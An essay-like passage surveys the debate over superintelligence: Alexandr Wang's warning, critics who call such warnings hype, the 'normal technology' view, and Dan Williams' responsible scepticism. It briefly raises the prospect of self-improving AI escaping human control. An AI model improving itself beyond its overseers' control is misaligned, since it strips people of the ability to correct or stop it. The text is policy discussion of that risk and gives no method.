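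Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in late November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams. He warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and argued that the industry should stop assuming superintelligence is inevitable. He is right to separate the claim that it is arriving from the claim that it is inevitable, because people might be able to build it and decide not to. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the warning but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

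Others think such warnings mislead the public. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Van Rooij and colleagues, who believe their Ingenia theorem shows that human-level AI is infeasible in practice, argue that mistaking current systems for minds gives us a poorer picture of human thinking. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that promises and warnings about superintelligence help sell AI products and draw attention away from the harm these products already do.

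These critics' concerns about surveillance, discrimination and concentrated power don't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, because existing systems can do all of this harm. The critics need their claim about feasibility only to conclude that governments should ignore superintelligence. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that superintelligence is extremely unlikely, and none of the arguments against human-level machines so far shows this.

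The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the same policies for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Their argument does not depend on machines being unable to reach human level. It is weakest on speed, because AI might spread faster than electric motors did if AI systems do much of the work of improving and installing other AI systems.

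The philosopher Dan Williams has a similar view of how fast AI will progress but gives more weight to the possibility that he is wrong. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. People who hold what he calls responsible scepticism accept that machines could in principle replicate human abilities, but expect each of these changes to be slower or less complete. Like Thorstad, he thinks extraordinary claims need unusually strong evidence.

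Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that the predictions might be right. thezvi argues that a plan for AI that would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027 is a bad plan, and that one that would work only in that case is equally bad. Someone who agrees with Williams could accept this advice even if they expect slow progress and think 2027 is very unlikely.
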